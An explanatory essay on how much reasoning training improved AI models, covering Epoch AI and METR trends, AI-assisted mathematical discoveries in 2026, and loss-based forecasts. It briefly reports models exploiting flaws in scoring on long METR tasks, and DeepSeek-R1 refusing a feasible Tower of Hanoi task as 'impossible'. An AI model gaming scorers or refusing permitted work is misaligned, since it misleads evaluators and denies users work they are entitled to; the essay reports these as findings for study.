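Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to put a price on the reasoning step. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. This ratio is called the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has three steps:

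1. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates benchmark scores to training compute for one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Find the point on the curve that matches the reasoning model's score, and read off the compute.
3. Divide this figure by the compute that the ordinary model actually used.

Comparing o1 with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of that science test, gave a figure of about 9. Other pairs of models and two mathematics benchmarks gave figures between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute. By this measure, it gave developers the benefit of a tenfold larger pretraining run for a small fraction of the compute that run would need.

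The estimate includes the gain from longer thinking as well as from training. Epoch AI could separate the two because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking. They contributed about equally, assuming that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. If the total gain was tenfold, each contributed a factor of about three. Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many output tokens, so users pay for its share of the gain with every question.

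Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. The curves don't account for other improvements in training methods and are fitted to few models, and nobody outside the companies knows which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. DeepSeek's models are a poor test because the released DeepSeek-V3 had already learned from an early version of R1, so comparing it with the final R1 would understate the gain.

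The size of the gain also varied by subject. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks and rose by more than five points on most of the others. Reasoning models were far ahead on competition mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but barely better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Ease of checking doesn't fully explain this variation, because some reasoning models also beat GPT-4.5 on a test of open-ended idea generation.

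### The acceleration of 2024

If the reasoning step improved models this much, the improvement should be visible in the overall trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two joined straight lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet on 8 April 2024, and the record rises by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

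That date makes it harder to credit reasoning models with the change. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after the end of the 90% interval for the change, which runs from March 2023 to August 2024. But the method required the two lines to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump.

In a later analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to ordinary models and reasoning models. The record rose by 6 points a year for ordinary models and by 14 for reasoning models. On the day o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. The two lines, if extended backward, cross around February 2024. So if scores jumped in September 2024 and then grew faster, a fit with joined lines would place the change several months too early, which is roughly what happened.

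The good fit of separate lines for reasoning and other models doesn't establish that reasoning training caused the acceleration, because researchers sorted the models by type before fitting them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the separate lines with seven other curves by how well each predicted later data. The separate lines did best on three of four measures, and they showed a one-time jump followed by growth two to three times faster than before. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. The trends also can't separate the effects of more reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought and more computation per answer, because developers began all three changes within the same few months.

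The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Progress on it followed a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks with these limits. There was also only about a year of earlier data, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, so the acceleration may be smaller in other areas.

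Pairs of related models show the jump more directly. Epoch AI scores DeepSeek-V3 at 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, at 139.7, a difference of about a year of progress at the old pace. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, below both R1 and o1 (142.7). GPT-5, trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, scored more than 12 points higher than it.

### METR's time horizons

The evaluation organisation METR measures progress by the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. It times human experts on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve to each model's success rate. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks and gave GPT-4 a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, o3 two hours and Claude Opus 4.5 more than five hours.

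| Models released since | Doubling time | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The trend is clearly steeper for recent models, but some of the steepness depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the estimated time horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days, although the models were mostly the same.

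Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in METR's data in October 2024, six months after the best-fitting date for the change in the ECI trend and one month after o1-preview. Because few models set records and the intervals are wide, it is hard to tell exactly whether the two trends changed pace at the same time. The dates are compatible with a common cause in the second half of 2024 but don't establish one.

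Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, METR's fit showed models' time horizons doubling every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours after METR corrected an error in its calculations. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes how this result made an earlier forecast look too low. The forecast's central estimate for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about half of that by February.

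The same essay warns against taking the 12 hours literally, because there are few very long tasks and many of them lack measured human times. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. Metavert adds that reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on these long tasks illegitimate, for instance because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

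The measure also has too few long tasks to test the most capable models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. The page listed no horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Its trend therefore provides little evidence about models released after the spring of 2026.

### A one-time gain

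A common objection is that this acceleration can't last. Reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute in 2024, so developers could multiply it many times over with little change in their total costs. Once it takes up a large share, each further increase costs as much as one in pretraining. On this view, progress sped up because developers were catching up on a cheap method they had neglected, and it will return to its old pace.

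*METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that such a gain would be equivalent to skipping about two years of ordinary progress. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven months for two years, they would end up about ten times longer than on the old trend. The essay forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. A commenter already sees signs of a slowdown in the 80% time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. In the commenter's reading, these stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly until o3 in April 2025 and then returned to their earlier slope at a higher level.

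The other data don't show a slowdown yet. METR's doubling time since 2023 was almost the same in October 2026 as in January, but there are probably too few recent models to reveal a change. The ECI is more up to date, and Epoch AI's line for reasoning models stayed straight from September 2024 to June 2026. No model released between then and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5, but that isn't evidence of a slowdown, since more than three months passed between the records of o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI has since changed the index's statistical method, so later scores may not be directly comparable.

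If progress later slows and the gain turns out to have happened only once, that would not show where the gain came from. Reinforcement learning could have used up the base models' latent ability, or it could have been adding new ability until it became too expensive to scale further.

### Drawn out or added

The releases do show that large gains were possible beyond what prompting had achieved. By February 2025, chain-of-thought prompting was three years old, and users had strong incentives to find a prompt that made GPT-4o good at mathematics. GPT-4o still scored 9.3% on AIME 2024, while o3-mini scored 87.3%. A 2023 estimate of language models' potential based on their best prompted performance would have been far too low.

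Forecasters disagree about whether this gain counts as elicitation. Those who think it does can argue that if less than 20% more compute has the effect of ten times as much pretraining, pretraining had probably already produced most of the ability. DeepSeek's researchers drew a similar conclusion from R1-Zero, and the reflective habits in V3-Base support it.

In a comment on a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a reader doubted that elicitation is a good description of reinforcement learning, arguing that the method had succeeded before frontier language models existed and that OpenAI was investing heavily in it. The first argument has force, because programs that learned Go from random play became superhuman with no pretrained ability to draw out. Reinforcement learning can therefore create skill, given enough practice and a reliable score. This does not show that it did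 so in language models, which start with far more knowledge and get far fewer attempts. The second argument is weaker, because a company would pay for higher scores whether training had drawn out the ability or added it.

The argument from low training compute is also incomplete, because training that uses little compute can still teach a well-prepared model something new, as it did in the experiments with invented functions. A tenfold compute-equivalent gain would look the same on a benchmark whether training had combined existing skills or made complete solutions more common.

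The reader also predicted that models would become more specialised, reaching top-level ability in fields with quick feedback and improving less elsewhere. The results so far partly match this prediction. Guo and colleagues report that R1 improved little on DeepSeek-V3 in software engineering, where slow tests had kept them from applying much reinforcement learning. But rewards would also draw out latent ability mainly in the fields where developers use them, so uneven gains fit both views.

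A more direct test would repeat the many-attempts comparison at this scale, on problems that only the trained model solves reliably. Outsiders can't do this with the models behind o3-mini or GPT-5, but they could with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which Liu and colleagues ran on their own machines.

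## What AI research results show about where the ability came from

The comparisons so far mostly used problems that people had already solved. Language models first produced new research results in 2023, with the help of a search program, a year before the first reasoning models.

### Search around an ordinary model

The program was FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied to the cap set problem. Take a grid with three positions along each of n dimensions, and choose points so that no three of them lie on a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges. Mathematicians know the size of the largest such set only for up to six dimensions. FunSearch worked as follows:

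1. People wrote an evaluator, which scores a candidate, and the skeleton of a program that builds a cap set. The skeleton adds points in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. The language model had to write only the function that sets the priorities.
2. The search program picked two earlier versions of this function, favouring those with high scores, and put them in a prompt with the better one last. The model continued the file with the next version.
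3. The evaluator ran the new function and stored it with its score, or discarded it if it failed.
4. Several populations of functions developed separately. From time to time, the program cleared the worst half of the populations and restarted them from the best functions in the others.

A file in which each version improves on the last works well with a text predictor, because the likely continuation is another attempt at improvement. It also gives the model earlier versions to build on, which a header naming a brilliant author does not.

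FunSearch sampled about a million times from Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code, without changing the network. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, although only 4 of 140 runs found one of that size.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also improved the lower bound on how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions. FunSearch's first program raised it from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in that program and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. More than four fifths of the improvement came after the researchers had narrowed the search.

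### How much of the credit belongs to the search

Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. The test was to find a particular symmetric set of 3,003 vectors.

| System | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| FunSearch with Codey | 2 of 5 |
| Only one earlier program in each prompt | 1 of 5 |
| No earlier programs, only the initial prompt | 0 of 5 |
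| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random changes instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to separate variants with similar scores, but the average scores showed that the skeleton and the feedback from earlier programs mattered most. Repeatedly sampling the same model from the initial prompt, as in a pass@k test, did much worse. The search also achieved a good deal without any language model. Even after more than 50 million programs, random changes never got closer than 240 vectors to the full set, though their best result may still have contained as much as 92% of it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had tuned these random changes by hand, with FunSearch's best programs in mind, so the language model also saved them a lot of problem-specific work.

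StarCoder is the most informative case for where research ability comes from. It is an open base model with 15 billion parameters, trained only to predict code. It never found the full set, but it found sets large enough to beat the best previously published bound. A base model can therefore contribute to a new result in mathematics if it is paired with a good search program and an exact checker. In this case, though, people had already narrowed the search space using the symmetry from the earlier run.

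Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, gives FunSearch's language model less credit, describing it as a source of mutations for a genetic algorithm, a long-established kind of search. Davis thinks the excitement about FunSearch is unwarranted and that its contribution to mathematics is not unusually great.

A model that rarely produces good ideas can still succeed if a search keeps each improvement it finds, for the same reason that checking each step makes long answers learnable. If a record-breaking program is ten improvements away and the model finds each one once in 1,000 attempts, the search needs about 10,000 attempts. Making all ten improvements at once would take about 10^30.

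This works only when a score shows partial progress. A cap set of 500 points is better than one of 480, but half a proof has no such score. A proof checker can confirm that a lemma is correct, but not that it helps prove the theorem.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applied the same approach with Gemini 2.0 Pro and Flash, which were stronger models but still not trained to reason at length. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) lists several of its results. One concerns Paul Erdős's 1955 problem of splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no single difference between members of the two groups occurs too often. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924. It made larger gains on other problems. Users of a later version also suggested mathematical methods for it to try.

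### Reinforcement learning on one open problem

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve leave the model unchanged, so it learns from its attempts only through the prompt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method, TTT-Discover, instead trains the model on the open problem itself. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, for 50 rounds of 512 attempts each.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt in proportion to exp(β × reward). At β = 50, an attempt with a reward of 1.1 gets 148 times the weight of one with a reward of 1.0. The method adjusts β during training to keep updates stable. It also starts new attempts from earlier solutions, favoring those that have led to good results or that it has rarely used.

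For comparison, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the best of 25,600 separate attempts by the untrained model, the same number as in training. The autocorrelation problems in the table concern how strongly a function overlaps with a shifted mirror image of itself. The last two rows give the running time, in microseconds, of a matrix routine on two types of chip.

| Problem | Best human result | Best of 25,600 attempts | TTT-Discover |
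|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation problem (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation problem (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix routine, A100 chip (lower is better) | 4,531.5 | 9,219.7 | 2,198.2 |
| Matrix routine, H100 chip (lower is better) | 1,371.1 | 5,390.3 | 1,161.2 |

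On Erdős's problem, 25,600 plain samples from the reasoning model were enough to beat both the human record and AlphaEvolve's, so a new result was latent in the model. On the matrix routine, the best program from 25,600 separate attempts took twice as long to run as the best human program on one chip and four times as long on the other, whereas TTT-Discover's program beat the human record on both.

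Training doesn't explain all of that difference, because TTT-Discover could also improve earlier solutions, while the separate attempts all started from scratch. OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, improves earlier solutions without training the model. With the same number of attempts, it scored between plain sampling and TTT-Discover on both autocorrelation problems, but below plain sampling on Erdős's problem. A length limit cut off many of its responses, so these scores probably understate what search can achieve without training. The methods had the same number of attempts but not the same amount of computation, because TTT-Discover needs more to update the model. A full TTT-Discover run cost about $500.

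Two of the model's solutions look like better combinations of known techniques, which fits the view that training assembles skills a model already has. For the matrix routine, the model merged small operations to reduce memory traffic, lowered the numerical precision and left the largest multiplication to an existing library. The competition's organisers called this "similar to the current best human solutions, but executed on better". For the first autocorrelation problem, the model used linear programming, as earlier human work had, then made further gains by concentrating on the constraints that were closest to binding.

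Training on one problem has limits too. TTT-Discover did not reach AlphaEvolve's record of 0.9610 on the second autocorrelation problem, and in another programming competition it did not significantly beat the best human entry. *CURIO* (2026) found that rewarding only the score produced less varied programs than also rewarding exploration, much as RLVR reduces variety on exam problems. Because gpt-oss-120b had already gone through reasoning training, these results show what more reinforcement learning adds to a reasoning model, not what its base model could have done.

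### A non-mathematician and sixty subagents

The results of 2026 went well beyond improving a numerical bound by writing better programs. In August, Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of one result, on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line, and an unreleased version of Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%.

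Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed, and Sumner asked it to try again. Over the next day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each work on part of a task. They wrote hundreds of Python scripts, ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. According to Anthropic, two subagents developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, 30 tried to develop new ideas without success, and 13 acted as validators. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going".

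The person therefore supplied the goal and the persistence, but almost no mathematics. The search was also small by the standards of FunSearch. Claude found a new theorem using 31 million tokens across both sessions, less than twice the 17 million that Yue and colleagues allowed, at most, for a single exam problem when comparing base and trained models. Claude had no score to measure how close it was, so much of the judging of which ideas were promising must have happened inside the model and its subagents.

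The proof combines existing results. Recent papers had shown how to use methods from 1973 without assuming the hypothesis, and Claude combined those methods with work from a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. The proof's new step was an inequality that treats the zeros on and off the line together.

Knowledge of this literature almost certainly came from pretraining or from papers that Claude read during the work, because right-or-wrong rewards carry too little information to teach it. Reinforcement learning could more plausibly have supplied the ability to pursue hundreds of ideas, divide the work and check it for a day and a half without losing track of the task. This explanation fits the idea of assembly, but it is an inference from the kind of work Claude did, and the result does not show it directly.

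### HAWK and the Navier–Stokes equations

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers cannot forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack while working with one researcher, in 60 hours and for about $100,000 in usage costs. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving 128 bits, for example, cuts that work from 2^128 operations to 2^64. HAWK's designers were the people best placed to dispute the attack, and they evidently accepted it, since they withdrew HAWK the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

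Specialists had not found the weakness in two years of review, so it is unlikely that the model merely repeated something from its training text. The researcher's contribution is harder to assess, because one person working with a model for 60 hours could have done anything from choosing the line of attack to restarting the model when it stopped.

OpenAI used far more computation in September. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that the predicted speed becomes infinite at some point. The question had been open for about 90 years. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the work took 10,000 agents 88 hours. That is about 100 years of running time in total. OpenAI published the proof as a paper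 and in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Formal verification took another 17 hours, according to Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026).

This result looks more like FunSearch than the August result does because it used a large number of agents. Using many agents can make up for a low success rate on each step, but not for an ability the model lacks. A checker can keep errors from accumulating as the agents pass results to one another.

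The result also drew on earlier human work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on a rival proof with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, asks what counts as an AI discovery when so much human research came before it. The dispute matters for the origin of research ability because choosing a workable method is a large part of research. If the agents started from a promising method, their achievement was carrying out a very long and difficult plan. If they found the method themselves, they also did the part that mathematicians usually consider the most creative.

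### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, developed in collaboration with Claude rather than from a single prompt. In the announcement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes starting from two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and guiding Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Alpöge says that from there "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." As an example, Alpöge says Claude proposed the length of the argument's chain of theta lifts, a construction that carries functions from one kind of symmetry to another. This length grows without limit, as the square root of the range of numbers under study, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

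The announcement's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. It begins with a related technique that OpenAI had just announced, so one company's AI-assisted result contributed to another's within weeks.

Lean did most of the checking, and without such a checker nobody could have trusted a proof this long, whoever wrote it. The proof fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes four independent checks, all of which finished without errors: compiling every file, listing the axioms that the theorems depend on, replaying the whole proof through Lean's core program, and checking it again with a second program written by other people. People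 then only had to confirm that the formal statements express the Riemann hypothesis.

Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that the human contribution was essential and that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Sumner's attempt in August offers some support for this, since it began with the same goal and almost no mathematical guidance and produced a significant partial result but not the proof. The comparison is loose because by November there were new techniques to build on and the model may have improved.

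On smaller problems, a person without expertise can get a new result from a model. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, got a proof of one of Erdős's conjectures from ChatGPT. Professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it, and the proof used a new method. Price's knowledge can't explain the result, so the mathematics must have come from the model.

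Single successes could reflect a lucky choice of problem. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis that djbinder published on LessWrong, therefore ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record for a full year was four. The analysis also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which often takes searching but not much understanding. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Most of the AI results therefore required a positive argument, which usually can't be given a FunSearch-style score.

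### Models that stop too early

Sumner's encouragement points to another gap between what a trained model can do and what it does by default. Anthropic reports that Claude at first doubted it could make meaningful progress, and that the messages seem to have helped it continue. *AI models need moral support to make discoveries* (2026) describes the same behaviour in Claude Mythos's work on cryptography. The prompts amounted to asking for a breakthrough and checking every few hours that the model was still looking for one, but the model kept trying to give up.

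Anthropic suggests that Claude's scepticism may come from training text about the difficulty of open problems and the limitations of AI. If so, the superior-author prompt failed for the same reason. Until 2026, almost every document about an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis described a failure or a crank, so a model that predicts text well should predict another failure. Reinforcement learning does not necessarily remove this tendency, since it mostly rewards success on problems with known answers.

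Mowshowitz reports that around the time of the proof, a user asked Claude how likely such a proof was within a 40-day window. Claude answered 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated for that level of effort. People were also far too pessimistic. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, and Williams recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. Claude's estimate may therefore have reflected what experts were writing more than any particular failure to judge its own abilities.

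If a message with no mathematical content, such as "Keep going", turns a failure into a new theorem, then the trained model could already prove the theorem, and large amounts of reinforcement learning had still left some research ability unelicited. Similarly, the opening word "Okay" showed that a base model could already solve many exam problems.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Encouragement also makes a model work longer, so some of its effect comes from more computation. In the August work, the second session also used about 60 subagents and went much deeper than the first. People also tend to write about the cases where persistence worked. To measure the effect of encouragement, a laboratory would have to give the same model the same number of tokens on many open problems, with and without encouragement, and count the correct results.

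A model can also be willing to continue a task without being able to complete it. *AI models need moral support to make discoveries* discusses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks on the grounds that this was impossible, although a language model can easily produce that much text. In the essay's own experiment, a small Qwen model whose tendency to refuse had been removed attempted the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves. It went wrong about halfway through, which exposed a real limit that the refusal had hidden.

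Giving up is also useful, because a model that never gives up on an open problem may eventually produce a convincing but wrong proof. That does little harm when Lean checks the proof, but it wastes a lot of time when an expert has to read it.

### Work that no program can check

The mathematical results above all had an exact checker, and HAWK's designers could examine a precise claim about their own system, but much research has neither. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

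In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This last weakness is serious because a model that can't recognise a better answer gains little from making more attempts or being told to continue. In mathematics, Claude's subagents could test an idea numerically and discard it, but a model that prefers its own mediocre report to a good one has no such test.

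*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Similarly, Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a test of scientific forecasting, gives an idea of the size of this difference. It gave models the papers that had most influenced a later AI paper and asked them to write that paper's title and abstract. Another model scored how closely the result matched the real paper's contribution, from 1 to 10. As a baseline, one of the influential papers, chosen at random, scored 4.31. GPT-4o scored 4.71, the reasoning model o3 scored 5.49 and GPT-5 scored 5.64. The step from GPT-4o to o3 closed about 15% of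 the gap to a perfect score, whereas on AIME 2024 the step from GPT-4o to the smaller o3-mini had closed 86%.

The two tests differ because a maths problem has one right answer, while the same earlier papers could lead to many good new ones. A low score here therefore doesn't mean the idea was bad. The scores also come from GPT-5, which might favour text like its own. But another result points in the same direction. When Ajith and colleagues had models generate a year's worth of papers, the papers were less varied and less novel than those people published in the same period.

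Like the uneven benchmark gains, this gap doesn't show whether reinforcement learning added ability or drew it out. Epoch AI's findings count somewhat against the idea that models are just as able at open-ended work but people fail to recognise good results without a checker, since the expert graders would have recognised them. However, the graders saw only what the models submitted, not the best of thousands of attempts.

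### The missing control

These results show that trained systems can do some kinds of research. To find out which stage of training supplied the ability, someone would have to give the matching base model the same problem, search program, tools, checker and number of tokens. The StarCoder runs in FunSearch come close, but that experiment didn't include a matching model with reasoning training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues matched the number of attempts, but both sides of their comparison started with a reasoning model.

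Only the laboratories that hold the base models could run this control for the 2026 results. Outsiders could run a smaller version with DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero. Erdős's 1955 problem would be a good place to start, since a program can score each attempt and a run with gpt-oss-120b cost only about $500. A fair test would need a problem whose best solution appeared after the models' training cutoff, and a way to keep that solution out of the prompts.

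The test should include problems where each small improvement raises the score, and long proofs without such a score. If only the parts of research ability are latent, the base model should do well on the scored problems, as StarCoder did, but fail at the proofs. If it stops improving even with frequent feedback, training probably added essential skills.

A base model could fail for reasons other than a lack of research ability. Base models often ignore instructions, repeat themselves and put answers in the wrong format, and few could coordinate 60 subagents as they are. The experimenters would first have to teach the base model to use the tools, with examples that contain no research. They would also have to choose a base model without mid-training on other models' reasoning, or allow for its effect. If a base model with this light preparation proved a theorem like the one Claude found in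 August, that would show that reinforcement learning had made that research ability more reliable and easier to use, but had not created it.

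## What this means for forecasts based on pretraining loss

Nobody has run that control experiment, but forecasters must still decide how much to rely on pretraining loss. The most developed loss-based forecast is the Direct Approach, which researchers at Epoch AI published in February 2023, a year and a half before the first reasoning model. It estimates how much computation would be enough to train a model whose scientific papers an expert couldn't tell from a human scientist's.

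### From loss to compute

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, start from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. If E is the entropy of human text, the remaining two terms, the reducible loss, equal the KL divergence per token between human text and the model. The method turns this number into a compute requirement in four steps:

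1. A judge reads a text token by token and has to decide whether a human or the model wrote it. An ideal judge knows the probability that each would give every token. This judge starts at even odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities at each token, and stops on reaching a chosen confidence.
2. On human text, each token shifts the logarithm of the odds by the reducible loss, on average. Dividing the evidence the judge needs by the reducible loss therefore gives the expected number of tokens.
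3. Human experts miss clues that an ideal judge would use, so they need more text. The method multiplies the number of tokens by a constant, the human slowdown factor.
4. The forecaster chooses how long a text the model must be able to write without detection, such as a scientific paper. This fixes the reducible loss the model needs, and the scaling formula gives the cheapest combination of parameters and data that reaches it.

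For a confidence of γ, the first three steps give

expected tokens = slowdown × (2γ − 1) × ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / reducible loss

Reaching 90% confidence takes 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76 nats, of evidence (a nat measures surprise using natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits). If the reducible loss is 0.01 nats per token, an ideal judge needs about 176 tokens. A judge 50 times slower needs about 8,800 tokens, roughly the length of a paper. The table repeats the calculation for other losses, using Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants and six operations per parameter per token.

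| Reducible loss per token | Ideal judge | Judge 50 times slower | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 nats | 7 tokens | 350 tokens | 5 × 10^23 operations |
| 0.1 nats | 18 tokens | 880 tokens | 2 × 10^26 |
| 0.03 nats | 59 tokens | 2,900 tokens | 4 × 10^29 |
| 0.01 nats | 176 tokens | 8,800 tokens | 6 × 10^32 |

The first row is close to Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained in 2022. Doubling the length of text the model must write without detection multiplies the required compute by about 90, because the reducible loss falls very slowly with compute.

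Small disagreements about the inputs therefore lead to very large disagreements about compute. Epoch AI's default settings put the slowdown factor at about 53, with a 15th percentile of 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. They put the required length at 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (an 80% interval). Both ranges came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. Raising the slowdown factor from 10 to 290 lowers the compute requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest measuring this factor by having volunteers read a text one word at a time and signal when they are 90% sure who wrote it.

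The forecasts also depend on the scaling constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) tries to reproduce Hoffmann and colleagues' fit and finds that the published constants do not match the data. The original fitting program stopped too early, and rounding added further errors. With the corrected constants, reaching a reducible loss of 0.01 nats takes about 3 × 10^30 operations, about 1/200 of the figure in the table.

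### From compute to dates

Epoch AI then built a model to estimate when the requirement will be met. It projects spending on the largest training runs, the price of computation and the progress of algorithms. It combines these into effective compute, which counts better algorithms as additional computation. In the model, transformative AI arrives when effective compute passes the requirement. The January 2024 version gave a 57% chance of this by 2030 and a median of 2029, but its 90th percentile was 2084.

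An earlier version of the Direct Approach model gave a median date of 2036. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* kept that version's compute requirement but replaced other inputs, where possible, with forecasts from participants in a forecasting tournament. The median moved to 2052 with the experts' forecasts and to 2065 with forecasts from superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records. So even people who accept the theory behind the Direct Approach can get dates decades apart by using different inputs.

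### Indistinguishability and competence

The method assumes that if no judge can tell a model's research from that of the scientists it imitates, the model is at least as competent as they are. If its research were worse, a good enough judge could identify it by its mistakes. Barnett and Besiroglu point out that Turing's imitation game relies on the same idea.

The converse is false, as they also note, because a program can play excellent Go in a style no one would mistake for a person's. Developers may find a way to reach human-level performance that takes less compute than imitation, so the compute requirement is only an upper bound.

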